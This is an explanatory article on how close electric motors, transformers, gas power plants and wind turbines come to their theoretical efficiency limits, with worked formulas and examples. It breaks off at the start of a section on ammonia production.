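# Technologies near their theoretical efficiency limits, and whether AI has such limits

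## What counts as a hard efficiency limit

The efficiency of a device is its useful output divided by its input. An electric motor that draws 100 kilowatts and delivers 95 at its shaft is 95% efficient. The other 5 kilowatts are its energy loss, mostly as heat. What counts as useful depends on what the user wants. An incandescent bulb turns only a few percent of its electricity into light, so it is inefficient as a lamp but would be efficient as a heater.

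Physics or mathematics limits how well many devices can perform, and in a few fields engineers have come so close to the limit that little remains to gain. The most efficient very large electric motors waste just under 1% of their input, though ordinary large motors waste several percent. The best silicon solar cells are within a few percentage points of the maximum efficiency that silicon allows, and the codes that protect data against noise can carry it at close to the fastest rate that information theory permits.

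For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether today's systems are close to a limit of this kind on the energy a calculation needs, on how well a language model can predict text, or on the highest score a test allows. If they are, the next question is whether reaching that limit would stop AI from becoming more capable.

### Bounds, ceilings and flat curves

A theoretical bound is a value that, by physical law or mathematics, no device or method of a stated kind can beat. A practical ceiling is the best value people think they can reach with known materials and methods. It falls short of the theoretical bound and moves when someone finds a better material or method.

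The U.S. Department of Energy's *Seawater desalination bandwidth study 2017* (2017) distinguishes the practical ceiling from the theoretical bound by setting out four levels for the energy needed to desalinate seawater. "Current typical" is what American plants used in 2016, and "state of the art" is what they could achieve with the best equipment already in use anywhere. The "practical minimum" adds technologies still under development, so it estimates the practical ceiling. The lowest level, the thermodynamic minimum, is a theoretical bound that the Department says no commercial plant can attain.

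Ordinary equipment often runs well below the highest efficiency technically achievable. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, a study of the United Kingdom, estimates that the country could cut its final energy demand by 25% if all its major energy-converting devices reached that limit. Two thirds of the saving would come from transport. For most technologies, the study finds that catching up with the best available models matters more than improving those models further.

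A curve that has gone flat is weaker evidence than either kind of limit. Gains may shrink because a bound is near, or because one design is running out, or because money and talent have gone elsewhere, and nobody can tell which from the curve alone. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced a long series of such misreadings in optical lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens. The smallest feature that the process can print follows a simple formula:

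smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ reflects the quality of the optics and the light-sensitive coating on the silicon. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1.0, the largest usable aperture to be 0.167, and the shortest usable wavelength to be about 0.24 micrometres. Those values give a smallest printable feature of 1.44 micrometres, and the industry expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to take over.

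The wavelength in the formula is a physical constraint, but the aperture of 0.167 came partly from industry practice. The machines then dominant used mirrors, which were hard to build with a larger aperture. Chip makers also wanted the depth over which an image stays sharp, equal to 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture², to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. Dividing this depth by the feature size, with k₁ at 1.0, gives 0.5 ÷ aperture, which is at least 3 only if the aperture is no more than 0.167. Chip makers later accepted a ratio of about one to one, which allowed apertures up to 0.50, and Nikon and Canon developed the larger lenses. Better coatings and tighter process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in more controlled settings. By 1994 the supposed limit was near 0.2 micrometres, about a seventh of the first figure. IBM alone had by then spent more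 than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

Progress did not stop at 0.2 either. In early 2002 one expert forecast that the 45-nanometre generation of chips would need a successor to optical lithography unless something new was invented. *A roadmap for optical lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, recounts that the industry later crossed that threshold "without fanfare". In the summary of a 2026 talk, Ronald Goossens puts k₁ below 0.30 for the most critical layers that manufacturers print with deep ultraviolet light. In Henderson's account, people who had spent years refining one design came to take the current performance of its parts for granted, and so mistook a practical limit for a theoretical one.

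### Where theoretical bounds come from

Conservation of energy gives the simplest bound: no machine delivers more energy than it takes in, so no motor can exceed 100%.

The second law of thermodynamics often sets a tighter limit. It says that the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never falls, so an engine can turn only part of the heat from a fire into motion. The same law means that erasing a bit of computer memory must release at least a tiny amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit.

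The third source is information theory and probability. The basic unit of information is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Theorists also use the nat, which is 1.443 bits and comes from using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Every noisy link has a channel capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which it can carry data with as few errors as desired. Every source of symbols, such as text, has an entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that knows the true probabilities and all the previous symbols. When the same input can have different correct labels, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. For example, if nine in ten people who draw a certain scrawl mean a 1 and the tenth means a 7, even the best possible reader will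 get one in ten of those scrawls wrong.

Some problems can be solved completely by mathematics. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), gives the example of checkers, where no program can play better than one that has worked out optimal play by considering every option.

A bound can be correct and still lie too far away to matter. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, calls such bounds loose, and finds that most of the known limits on computing are either loose or can be circumvented. For example, calculations from basic physical constants by the physicists Seth Lloyd and Lawrence Krauss would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 and 600 years respectively. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time projected only 10 to 20 more years, for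 economic as well as technical reasons. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* itself cautions that designers may never attain the limits it derives, however ingenious they become.

### What a bound assumes

Every efficiency limit applies to a particular kind of device, and a different kind may exceed it. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single light-absorbing material, which comes to about 33% for sunlight at the Earth's surface. Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019) insist in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* that this figure is meaningful only under the model's five assumptions. Tandem cells, which stack two or more absorbing materials, fall outside the model and can exceed 33%.

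An assumption that seems generous can lower a calculated efficiency limit. Shockley and Queisser assumed that a solar cell absorbs every photon (particle of light) with enough energy to free an electron. Bercx, Saniz and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework*, kept the rest of the physics, and calculated a higher efficiency for some materials. A good absorber is necessarily a good emitter, so a cell that absorbs every such photon also loses more energy by emitting light. A thinner, less perfect absorber can therefore be more efficient, most often in materials whose electrons need little energy to break free.

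In a similar case, opticians long held that a light microscope could not resolve detail finer than half a wavelength. Three scientists won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for getting past this limit with the help of fluorescent molecules, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Surpassing the limitations of the light microscope* (2014) describes the old figure as a "presumed limitation". Light still blurs as it did before, but the old limit assumed that neighbouring molecules all glow at once. With the new methods, only a few glow at a time, so their blurred spots don't run together.

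Bounds from information theory have conditions too. Claude Shannon's limit on the rate of a noisy link applies only to reproducing at one place the symbols that a source produced at another. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) stresses how narrow that task is and points to message identification, in which the receiver wants to know only whether the sender chose one particular message and the traffic can shrink exponentially. Limits disagree where a field has not settled on its assumptions. *Efficiency limits for photoelectrochemical water-splitting* (2016) notes that published ceilings for devices that make hydrogen from sunlight and water vary with each calculation's assumptions.

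None of these cases breaks a physical law. A fairly mechanical check is to list everything that flows into and out of the device, confirm that energy balances and total entropy does not decrease, and then identify which of the limit's assumptions the device does not satisfy. A claim is false if it requires energy from nowhere or a machine that runs indefinitely by turning heat at a single temperature entirely into work.

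A light-emitting diode with an efficiency of 231% passes this check. Santhanam, Gray and Ram (2012), in *Thermoelectrically Pumped Light-Emitting Diodes Operating above Unity Efficiency*, supplied the diode with 29.9 picowatts of electricity (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt) and detected 69 ± 11 picowatts of light. They applied 70 microvolts, and each photon that came out carried about 7,000 times the electrical energy supplied to each electron. About 3 electrons in 10,000 produced a photon that left the device, so the light output was a little over 2 times the electrical input (7,000 × 3/10,000), which is roughly the efficiency they measured.

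The extra energy was heat. The experimenters held the diode at 135 °C, and it drew heat from its own material, which the surroundings replaced. The second law of thermodynamics allows this because incoherent light carries entropy away. The 100% limit applies only if electricity is the sole input. A diode in this state works as a heat pump, so the limit for heat pumps applies instead. However, the efficiency rises only as the output falls towards zero, and 69 picowatts is far too little to light a room.

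Markov writes that when a limit obstructs progress, understanding its assumptions "is a key to circumventing it". But a new design that circumvents one limit can have a limit of its own, as with the diode.

### Measuring the distance that remains

The three common ways to state a gap can make the same improvement look very different. Suppose a hypothetical power converter draws 100 kilowatts, and its makers raise its efficiency from 98% to 99%, then to 99.5%.

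| Efficiency | Useful output | Energy loss | Remaining gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 kW | 2 kW | 1.020 |
| 99% | 99 kW | 1 kW | 1.010 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 kW | 0.5 kW | 1.005 |

The first step, from 98% to 99% efficiency, is a gain of one percentage point. It removes 50% of the remaining losses, since the waste falls from 2 kilowatts to 1. The remaining gain factor is how many times better the measure could still become, calculated as the bound divided by today's best value. Here that is 100% divided by the efficiency, which falls from 1.020 to 1.010 because useful output has risen by about 1% and could rise by only about 1% more.

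When a converter improves from 98% to 99% efficiency, its waste heat halves. That matters to the engineer who must remove the heat, because the converter can now use a smaller cooling system. The person paying for the electricity saves only about 1% for the same output, and all later halvings of the waste together can add at most about another 1% to the output. Percentage points alone don't show these differences. A device that improves from 20% to 21% also gains one point, but its output grows by 5% and its waste hardly changes.

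When the bound is below 100%, the gap is measured to the bound. If the second law limits an engine to 60% efficiency and it now reaches 45%, it can improve by at most 15 percentage points, a factor of 1.33. The engine must reject the remaining 40% of the input in any case, so that share is not part of the gap. When a lower value is better, as with the energy needed per cubic metre of fresh water, the factor is calculated the same way after inverting the measure to output per unit of energy.

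Engineers write some of these factors in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 3 dB is a factor of about 2. The converter at 99% is 0.04 dB from its bound. For very large gaps, people count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A large electric motor with an efficiency of 99.13% has a remaining gain factor of 1.009, so even a perfect motor would deliver less than 1% more mechanical energy from the same electricity.

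## Electric motors and power transformers

Transformers, like electric motors, have a theoretical limit of 100% efficiency. Many waste less than half a percent of the energy they receive, which puts them closer to the limit than the best large motors. A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. The grid needs transformers because transmitting the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which heats the wires less. Motors and transformers both consist mainly of copper or aluminium windings around steel cores, so they waste energy in mostly the same ways.

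### Where the energy goes

Electricity entering a motor first passes through stationary windings, whose resistance turns some of it into heat:

heat in a winding = current² × resistance

Doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat produced by its resistance. That resistance is the metal's resistivity times the wire's length, divided by its cross-sectional area, so thicker wire wastes less energy.

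The current magnetises the steel core, and because the current alternates, the magnetism in the steel keeps reversing. Each reversal forces small magnetised regions in the steel to realign, and this takes energy that comes back as heat. Engineers call the effect hysteresis and fit it with an empirical formula:

hysteresis heat per unit volume = k × f × Bⁿ

Here f is the frequency of the supply, B is the peak flux density (the strength of the magnetic field in the steel, in tesla), n lies between about 1.6 and 2, and k depends on the steel. The changing field also drives loops of current, called eddy currents, through the steel itself. For a thin sheet they produce

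eddy-current heat per unit volume = π² × B² × d² × f² ÷ (6 × resistivity)

where d is the thickness of the sheet. Because of the d², makers build cores from stacks of thin, insulated sheets: halving the thickness cuts this heat to a quarter. They also add silicon to the steel to raise its resistivity.

The power then crosses an air gap to the rotor, the part that turns. In an induction motor, the most common industrial type, the moving field creates current in the rotor only if the rotor turns slightly slower than the field. The fractional shortfall in speed, called slip, equals the share of the power crossing the gap that becomes heat in the rotor, so a rotor that turns 1% slower than the field loses 1% of that power. The rotor of a synchronous motor gets its magnetism from direct current or permanent magnets and turns exactly in step with the field. This lack of slip is one reason the most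 efficient very large motors are synchronous.

Bearing friction uses a little of the shaft power, roughly in proportion to speed. The power lost to air drag on the rotor grows much faster, roughly as air density × speed³ × diameter⁵, so many large power-station generators run in hydrogen, which is about a fourteenth as dense as air.

The remaining losses are called stray losses. They occur because some of the magnetic field leaks out of its intended path and drives currents in bolts, clamps and the casing, and because current spreads unevenly through thick conductors. These effects have no simple formula, but they grow roughly with the square of the current. Testers often measure them by subtracting all the other losses from the total.

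A transformer has no shaft or air gap, so its only significant losses are winding, core and stray losses. The core heats up whenever the transformer is connected, even when nobody is using power, so engineers call this heat the no-load losses.

### Why large machines waste less

Suppose a builder doubles every dimension of a transformer but keeps the current per square millimetre of wire and the flux density in the steel the same. The wires have four times the cross-section, so they carry four times the current. The core also has four times the cross-section, so each turn of wire produces four times the voltage. Power is voltage times current, so it rises sixteenfold. The heat depends on the volume of copper and steel, which rises only eightfold. In general, for a size L:

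power ∝ L⁴

energy losses ∝ L³

wasted share ∝ 1/L, which is 1 ÷ (power to the ¼)

The same rule roughly holds for motors that turn at the same speed. Large machines are harder to cool, because a machine twice as large in every dimension produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface area.

American minimum efficiencies for distribution transformers, which step power down for homes and businesses, follow this rule closely. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2024) lists the current minimums, which allow a single-phase unit filled with insulating liquid to waste 1.30% of its power at a rating of 10 kVA and 0.45% at 833 kVA. (A kVA, or kilovolt-ampere, is a kilowatt when voltage and current rise and fall together.) The larger unit has 83 times the rating, and the fourth root of 83 is about 3, so the rule predicts a loss of 0.43%. This check is not fully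 independent, because the Department models a few representative sizes and scales the results to the others.

The rule does not hold where currents get very large. In data from the manufacturer Eaton, which the Department of Energy cites, the best achievable efficiency rises with size up to a point and then falls. With ordinary core steel and a 208-volt output, this peak is at 500 kVA, where each output line carries 1,389 amperes and stray and eddy-current losses in the conductors grow disproportionately.

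### The record motors

The Swiss engineering company ABB claims the efficiency record for large synchronous motors. Its latest record-holder, a 56-megawatt motor, reached 99.13% in testing. It will drive an Indian steelworks' plant for separating air into oxygen and nitrogen. ABB set its previous record in 2017 with a 44-megawatt motor for a similar plant. That motor reached 99.05% in ABB's tests, above the 98.8% in its contract. ABB gave the typical range for such motors as 98.2–98.8% at the time of the 2017 record and 98.2–98.5% at the time of the latest one.

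All these figures come from the manufacturer. Montague (2025), in *ABB motor sets new world record by achieving 99.13% energy efficiency*, dates the second announcement to 28 May 2025 and cites no independent test. Efficiencies this high are also hard to measure. The two records differ by 0.08 percentage points, or about 45 kilowatts on a 56-megawatt motor, which is less than a 0.1% error in a single power reading. Testers of large machines therefore usually measure each energy loss separately and add up the losses.

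Some of the gain since 2017 may come from size. The newer motor is 1.27 times as powerful, and by the fourth-root rule that alone would cut the share of power it wastes from 0.95% to about 0.89%, compared with the measured 0.87%. The rule is rough and the two motors may turn at different speeds, but the comparison suggests that eight years of engineering at the frontier gained only a few hundredths of a percentage point beyond the effect of size.

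ABB says that the motor will save about 61 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 25 years compared with its standard design, which is 98.64% efficient. The arithmetic, for a motor delivering 56 megawatts at its shaft, is as follows:

- Standard design: 56 ÷ 0.9864 = 56.77 megawatts of input, so 772 kilowatts wasted.
- Record design: 56 ÷ 0.9913 = 56.49 megawatts of input, so 491 kilowatts wasted.
- Saving: 281 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 25 years = 61.5 GWh.

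The claim therefore holds if the motor runs at full load for every hour of 25 years. An air separation plant runs nearly all the time, but any stoppage or period of lower load would reduce the saving. ABB values the saving at $5.9 million, which implies an electricity price of just under 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The record design cuts the standard motor's waste by 36% but its electricity use by only 0.5%. A motor with no losses would save another 108 GWh over the same 25 years, worth about $10 million at ABB's price. The motor's electricity over that period would cost about $1.2 billion.

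### Small motors and their efficiency classes

Small motors waste a much larger share of their input than large ones. International efficiency classes for motors run from IE1 to IE5, the most efficient, and each class sets different requirements for different motor sizes. For a common type of four-pole induction motor on a 50-hertz supply, IE3 requires an efficiency of 82.5% at 0.75 kilowatts and 95.0% at 75 kilowatts. The larger motor wastes 5% of its input instead of 17.5%, a factor of 3.5, close to the 3.2 predicted by the fourth-root rule. IE4 requires 96.0% at 75 kilowatts, which cuts the waste by a fifth.

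The European Union uses these classes to set legal minimums. Since 2021, motors from 0.75 to 1,000 kilowatts have had to meet IE3, and those from 0.12 to 0.75 kilowatts IE2 (Controls, Drives & Automation, *Ecodesign Step 2*). Since 1 July 2023, induction motors between 75 and 200 kilowatts have had to meet IE4 (IEA 4E, *IE4 motors are required in the EU*).

The 2021 rules added many small motors that together use relatively little electricity. The previous regulation covered 88 million motors, which used 903 terawatt-hours in 2020. The European Commission estimates that the new one covers more than four times as many motors, which together use only about 1.5 times as much electricity. It excludes the very largest motors. ABB says that motors above 3 megawatts are a small part of the world's stock but convert about 25% of the energy that motors turn into motion.

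### The load at which a transformer is most efficient

The efficiency of a transformer depends on how heavily its users load it. Let S be its rated power, P₀ the constant no-load losses in the core, and Pₖ the losses at full load, which arise mostly in the windings. At a fraction x of full load, the current is x times its full value, so the losses in the windings are x²Pₖ. The energy wasted per unit of energy delivered is

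(P₀ + x²Pₖ) ÷ xS = P₀/(xS) + xPₖ/S

As the load rises, the first term falls, because the fixed core losses are spread over more output, and the second term rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

x²Pₖ = P₀, or x = √(P₀/Pₖ)

So a transformer is most efficient at the load where the losses in the windings equal the losses in the core.

The American minimum for a 1,000 kVA three-phase, liquid-filled transformer is 99.43%, measured at half load. If its maker designs it to be most efficient at exactly that load, the figures come out like this:

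| Load | Output | Core losses | Winding losses | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 kW | 1.43 kW | 0.06 kW | 98.53% |
| 25% | 250 kW | 1.43 kW | 0.36 kW | 99.29% |
| 50% | 500 kW | 1.43 kW | 1.43 kW | 99.43% |
| 100% | 1,000 kW | 1.43 kW | 5.73 kW | 99.29% |

Real designs are close to this. Howard, a transformer maker, told the Department of Energy that losses under load are typically 3 to 5 times the no-load losses, and 7 to 8 times in high-current units. By the formula, ordinary units are most efficient at 45–58% of their rated load, and high-current units at 35–38%.

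A transformer that does well in the official test can do worse in use. The American test for low-voltage dry transformers, which are cooled by air instead of liquid, uses 35% load. Manufacturers told the Department of Energy that these transformers typically run at 65–80% load in data centres, and that at such loads, losses in the windings matter much more than losses in the core.

### Amorphous-metal cores

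Most distribution transformers in the United States have cores of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up with the magnetic field. The alternative is amorphous metal, an alloy cooled so fast from its molten state that no crystals form. Its magnetism reverses more easily without crystal boundaries, which reduces hysteresis. The metal comes as a ribbon about a tenth as thick as ordinary core steel, which reduces eddy currents. Together, these effects reduce no-load losses by about 50–70%, according to the Department of Energy.

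The drawback is that amorphous metal saturates (cannot be magnetised further) at a lower flux density. The core therefore needs a larger cross-section to carry the same magnetic flux, which makes each turn of wire around it longer. Several manufacturers told the Department that amorphous transformers need 20–25% more material. The utility Portland General Electric said its 25 kVA pole-mounted amorphous unit is roughly as big as a 50 kVA conventional one, and put the extra purchase price at 15–20%.

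Those comparisons don't always hold the efficiency constant. A conventional transformer can also reach a higher efficiency, but only if its maker enlarges the core so the steel runs at a lower flux density. Eaton's data show that meeting the efficiency the Department proposed in 2023 would make a conventional transformer 50% heavier, while an amorphous one would weigh about 1% more than today's conventional design. The amorphous unit would then be smaller. Which is cheaper depends on the efficiency that buyers or regulators demand.

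A factory also needs different machinery to make amorphous cores. The Department found that amorphous transformers already compete on price in many sizes, but the vast majority of American shipments use conventional cores because factories have the equipment to make them. In Canada, over 90% of liquid-filled distribution transformers sold have amorphous cores. Commenters worried that amorphous cores are brittle and noisy, but the Department judged that better manufacturing had largely solved both problems.

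### The American transformer standard

The standard that the Department adopted in April 2024 tells manufacturers to reduce energy losses by 5% in some liquid-filled transformers and by 20% in others. It applies to units made from 23 April 2029. A few of the minimums show how small the changes look as efficiencies:

| Liquid-filled transformer | Minimum now | Minimum from 2029 | Cut in energy losses |
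|---|---|---|---|
| Single-phase, 25 kVA | 98.95% | 99.00% | 5% |
| Single-phase, 167 kVA | 99.33% | 99.46% | 19% |
| Three-phase, 300 kVA | 99.27% | 99.42% | 21% |
| Three-phase, 1,000 kVA | 99.43% | 99.46% | 5% |

Oddly, a 300 kVA transformer will have to be more efficient than a 500 kVA one, whose minimum is 99.38%. The Department chose which sizes would face stricter standards so that the country's existing capacity to make amorphous metal, about 45,000 tonnes a year, could nearly meet the demand, which it estimated at about 48,000 tonnes. American distribution transformers use about 225,000 tonnes of core steel a year, roughly equal to the world's capacity for amorphous metal. Utility Dive reports that the 2023 proposal would have required amorphous metal for about 95% of the steel in distribution transformers, while the final rule allows roughly 75% to remain grain-oriented.

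The rule is still in force, but its future is uncertain. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) asked for evidence on how the standard affects national security, domestic manufacturing and the supply of materials. The request followed a presidential determination in April that transformers and their core steel are essential to national defence. The comment period closed on 15 July. Walton (2026) reports in *DOE mulls changes to Biden-era transformer rule, raising utility concerns* that utilities broadly oppose any change.

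In July 2026, the Department also proposed making stricter standards harder to adopt. According to National Law Review's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process*, energy savings would count as significant only if a rule cut energy use by at least 10% over 30 years, or saved at least 2 quads (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, about 293 terawatt-hours). The 2024 standard would pass both tests for liquid-filled transformers, since the Department expects it to save 13%, or 2.73 quads.

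### What the last percent costs

A designer can reduce the heat in a winding by using thicker wire. Doubling the copper halves the resistance, and therefore the heat at the same current. Suppose a winding contains 100 kilograms of copper and wastes 2 kilowatts. Adding 100 kilograms saves 1 kilowatt. Halving the waste again takes another 200 kilograms and saves only half a kilowatt, a quarter as much per added kilogram. The core has similar diminishing returns, because lowering the flux density reduces the loss per kilogram of steel but requires more steel.

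Enlarging a transformer's core can also increase losses in its windings. Eaton told the Department of Energy that a larger core needs thicker conductors, which have higher stray and eddy-current losses and so must be made thicker still. Eventually the maker has to switch from aluminium to copper windings, which raises the price sharply. Carte, another manufacturer, said that for one 1,500 kVA design with a 208-volt output, it could cut energy losses by at most 5% with conventional steel, and that doing so would raise the cost by 95%.

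How efficient to make a motor or transformer depends on the prices of materials and electricity. In 1881 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, showed that the most economical thickness for an electric cable is the one at which the yearly cost of the metal equals the yearly cost of the energy the cable wastes. Motors and transformers are more complicated, but similar logic applies, so extra copper and steel pay off best in machines that run all day on expensive electricity. ABB says its record motor pays back its extra cost in just over three months. With savings of about $236,000 a year, that implies the better design costs only about $60,000 more. If the same motor ran for 1,000 hours a year, the payback would take more than two years.

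Raising a small 0.75-kilowatt motor from IE2 (79.6%) to IE3 (82.5%) saves only about 33 watts, or roughly $3 a year at 1,000 hours of use and the same electricity price. Few buyers would seek out the more efficient motor for that saving, which is part of the case for legal minimum efficiencies.

The answer also depends on who pays and how much they value future savings. Metglas, the American maker of amorphous metal, told the Department that about 10% of new transformers had amorphous cores in 1992, but that the share then fell, largely because fewer utilities considered lifetime energy costs when buying. The Department estimates that the 2024 standard for liquid-filled transformers will bring net benefits of $3.41 billion with future savings discounted at 3% a year, and $0.56 billion at 7%.

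### Superconducting machines

Superconductors have no resistance to a steady current when cold enough, so they can carry far more current than copper through the same cross-section. A superconducting winding can also produce fields well above 2 tesla, roughly where steel saturates. Higher current and stronger fields let a smaller, lighter motor or generator deliver the same power at the same speed. The savings in size and weight matter most on ships and aircraft and at the top of wind turbines.

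Superconductors improve efficiency only slightly, because copper machines already waste little energy. Most designs use a superconductor only in the rotor, which carries direct current, because superconductors waste some energy when the current alternates. If the rotor winding accounts for a quarter of the 491 kilowatts that ABB's record motor wastes, eliminating that heat would raise the motor's efficiency from 99.13% to about 99.35%, not counting the power used for refrigeration.

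The second law of thermodynamics requires a refrigerator to use at least 2.9 watts to move one watt of heat from 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, to a room at 300 kelvin, and at least 9 watts to move it from 30 kelvin. Real refrigerators need several times these minimums, so a few kilowatts of heat leaking into the cold rotor could cancel much of the gain.

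## Heat engines, wind turbines and ammonia plants

An electric motor could in principle turn all its electricity into motion. Gas-burning power stations and wind turbines have theoretical limits well below 100%, because a power station cannot turn all its heat into motion and a turbine cannot take all the energy out of the wind. For a plant that makes ammonia, the raw material of nitrogen fertiliser, the limit is the minimum energy needed to make a tonne.

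### The Carnot limit

A heat engine takes in heat Qh from a source at temperature Th, turns some of it into work W, and rejects the rest, Qc, to surroundings at a lower temperature Tc. Both temperatures are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. Energy conservation gives

W = Qh − Qc

Heat also carries entropy, equal to the amount of heat divided by the temperature at which it flows. By the second law, an engine that returns to its starting state after every cycle has to expel at least as much entropy as it takes in:

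Qc/Tc ≥ Qh/Th

The only way to do this is to reject some heat. Combining the two lines gives

efficiency = W/Qh ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

The highest efficiency a heat engine can reach, called the Carnot limit, depends only on the temperatures of its heat source and its surroundings, as the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824. With steam at 565 °C and surroundings at 25 °C, the limit is 64%. Engineers can do little to change the temperature of the surroundings, so they have raised the temperature of the source.

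Power stations have become much more efficient since 1900, but the gains have slowed. *The rise and stall of world electricity efficiency* (Pinto, Henriques and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's power stations turned 6% of their primary energy into electricity in 1900, 31% in 1950, 39% in 1980 and 43% in 2017. Part of the rise after 2005 came from wind and solar power, which the paper's method counts as 100% efficient.

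### The most efficient gas power plants

The most efficient fuel-burning power stations are combined-cycle plants. Hot combustion gas drives one turbine, and its exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine, so the plant extracts work twice while the gas cools toward the temperature of its surroundings.

Siemens Energy set the efficiency record for a combined cycle power plant, 64.18%, at the Keadby 2 station in Lincolnshire, England, in May 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. External companies evaluated the test results, which had been corrected to standard conditions, Modern Power Systems reports. GE, which made earlier record-holders, reported 62.22% net of the plant's own electricity use at Bouchain in France in 2016, and later 63.08% gross at another plant. Net and gross figures are not strictly comparable, but the record rose by only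 about two points between 2016 and 2024. A Turkish plant that opened in May 2026 should exceed 63% net, according to POWER.

How close 64.18% is to the Carnot limit depends on the temperature of the gas entering the turbine. Take 1,600 °C (1,873 K) as a round figure for the hottest class of gas turbine, and 15 °C (288 K), the standard test condition, for the surroundings:

1 − 288/1,873 = 84.6%

The record plant reaches 76% of that. A firing temperature 100 degrees higher or lower changes the share by less than a point.

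This comparison is a little harsh on the plant, because the gas does not take in all its heat at 1,600 °C. The compressor delivers air at perhaps 800 K, and the burning fuel heats it from there to 1,873 K. For a gas with constant heat capacity, the average temperature that matters for entropy is

(1,873 − 800) ÷ ln(1,873/800) ≈ 1,260 K

which lowers the limit to about 77%. The record plant reaches 83% of this figure.

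A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity without burning the fuel, so neither limit applies to it. In principle, natural gas could yield about 1.04 times as much work as the heat value that plant makers use to rate efficiency, according to the table that Pinto and colleagues use. Against that bound, the record plant's remaining gain factor is 1.62, compared with 1.32 against the simple Carnot limit and 1.20 against the stricter one.

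The practical limit for plants that burn fuel is much closer. Cullen (2009) judged in *Engineering Fundamentals of Energy Efficiency* that their efficiency was unlikely to rise much above 65%, at a time when the best were approaching 60%. The fuel's flame temperature and the turbine blades both limit efficiency. The gas is hotter than the blades' alloys can withstand, so air taken from the compressor has to cool them, which reduces output.

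### Why a Carnot engine delivers no power

Heat flows from one body to another only if their temperatures differ. To reach the Carnot limit, the highest efficiency its temperatures allow, an engine would have to take in heat while its working gas was as hot as the source. The heat would then flow infinitely slowly, so the engine would produce no power.

In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn asked how efficient an engine is when it produces as much power as it can. In a simplified version of their model, heat reaches the engine through a wall at a rate K × (Th − T), where T is the temperature on the engine's side, and the engine itself works perfectly between T and Tc:

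power = K × (Th − T) × (1 − Tc/T)

If T is close to Th, hardly any heat gets through. If T is close to Tc, plenty of heat gets through but the engine can convert little of it. The power peaks at T = √(Th × Tc), where

efficiency at maximum power = 1 − √(Tc/Th)

Curzon and Ahlborn put a wall at the cold end as well and got the same formula. For 1,873 K and 288 K it gives 60.8%. The model also shows how much power an engine gives up by aiming higher:

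| Efficiency | Power, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 60.8% | 100% |
| 64.2% | 99% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 84% | 9% |
| 84.6% (Carnot) | 0% |

The Curzon–Ahlborn value is an engine's efficiency at maximum power, and an engine can exceed it by running at slightly lower power. People sometimes present it as a more realistic version of the Carnot limit, partly because it came close to the measured efficiency of the three power stations in the 1975 paper. But one of those stations, a Canadian nuclear plant, exceeded it, at 30% against a predicted 28%, and the Keadby plant does too. Anyone who pays for fuel has reason to run below maximum power, since in this model the first few points of efficiency gained reduce output very little.

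The formula also assumes that heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference and that the engine has no friction or other internal losses. Different assumptions give different values. The formula fits gas turbines particularly badly because their fuel burns inside the working gas instead of heating it through a wall.

### The Betz limit on wind turbines

A wind turbine takes energy from moving air by slowing it down. If it stopped the air completely, the air would pile up behind the rotor and block the flow, but if it did not slow the air at all, it would capture no energy. The German physicist Albert Betz calculated in 1920 how much a turbine should slow the air to capture the most energy.

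Let the wind arrive at speed v and leave, far downstream, at a fraction r of that speed. Conservation of momentum and energy together require the air to cross the rotor at the average of the two speeds, v(1 + r)/2. The turbine takes a share 1 − r² of the kinetic energy of the air that crosses. As a share of the energy that would have passed through the same area with no turbine there, its power is

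½ × (1 + r) × (1 − r²)

An ideal wind turbine captures the largest share of the wind's power when it slows the air to one third of its original speed. The air then crosses the rotor at two thirds of the wind speed and gives up eight ninths of its kinetic energy. The turbine therefore captures 2/3 × 8/9 = 16/27, or 59.3%, of the power that undisturbed wind would carry through the rotor's area.

Modern rotors capture about 45–50% of the wind's power at their best wind speeds. This is 76–84% of the Betz limit, so their output could improve by a factor of at most 1.2–1.3. Drag on the blades, air slipping around their tips, and the energy lost to spinning the air behind the rotor all contribute to the gap.

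Turbine makers have gained far more from building larger turbines than from closing this gap. A rotor that captures 50% of the wind's power instead of 48% produces about 4% more, while blades 10% longer sweep 21% more area. Taller towers also reach faster wind, and the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed.

Betz's calculation assumes a single thin rotor in open air. Two rotors, one behind the other, have a limit of 16/25, or 64%, because the second can take energy from air that the first has slowed. A funnel-shaped duct around the rotor can draw in more air and raise the output per square metre of rotor above the 16/27 limit. But the duct is large, and much of the advantage disappears when output is calculated per square metre of the duct's opening instead.

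### The energy needed to make ammonia

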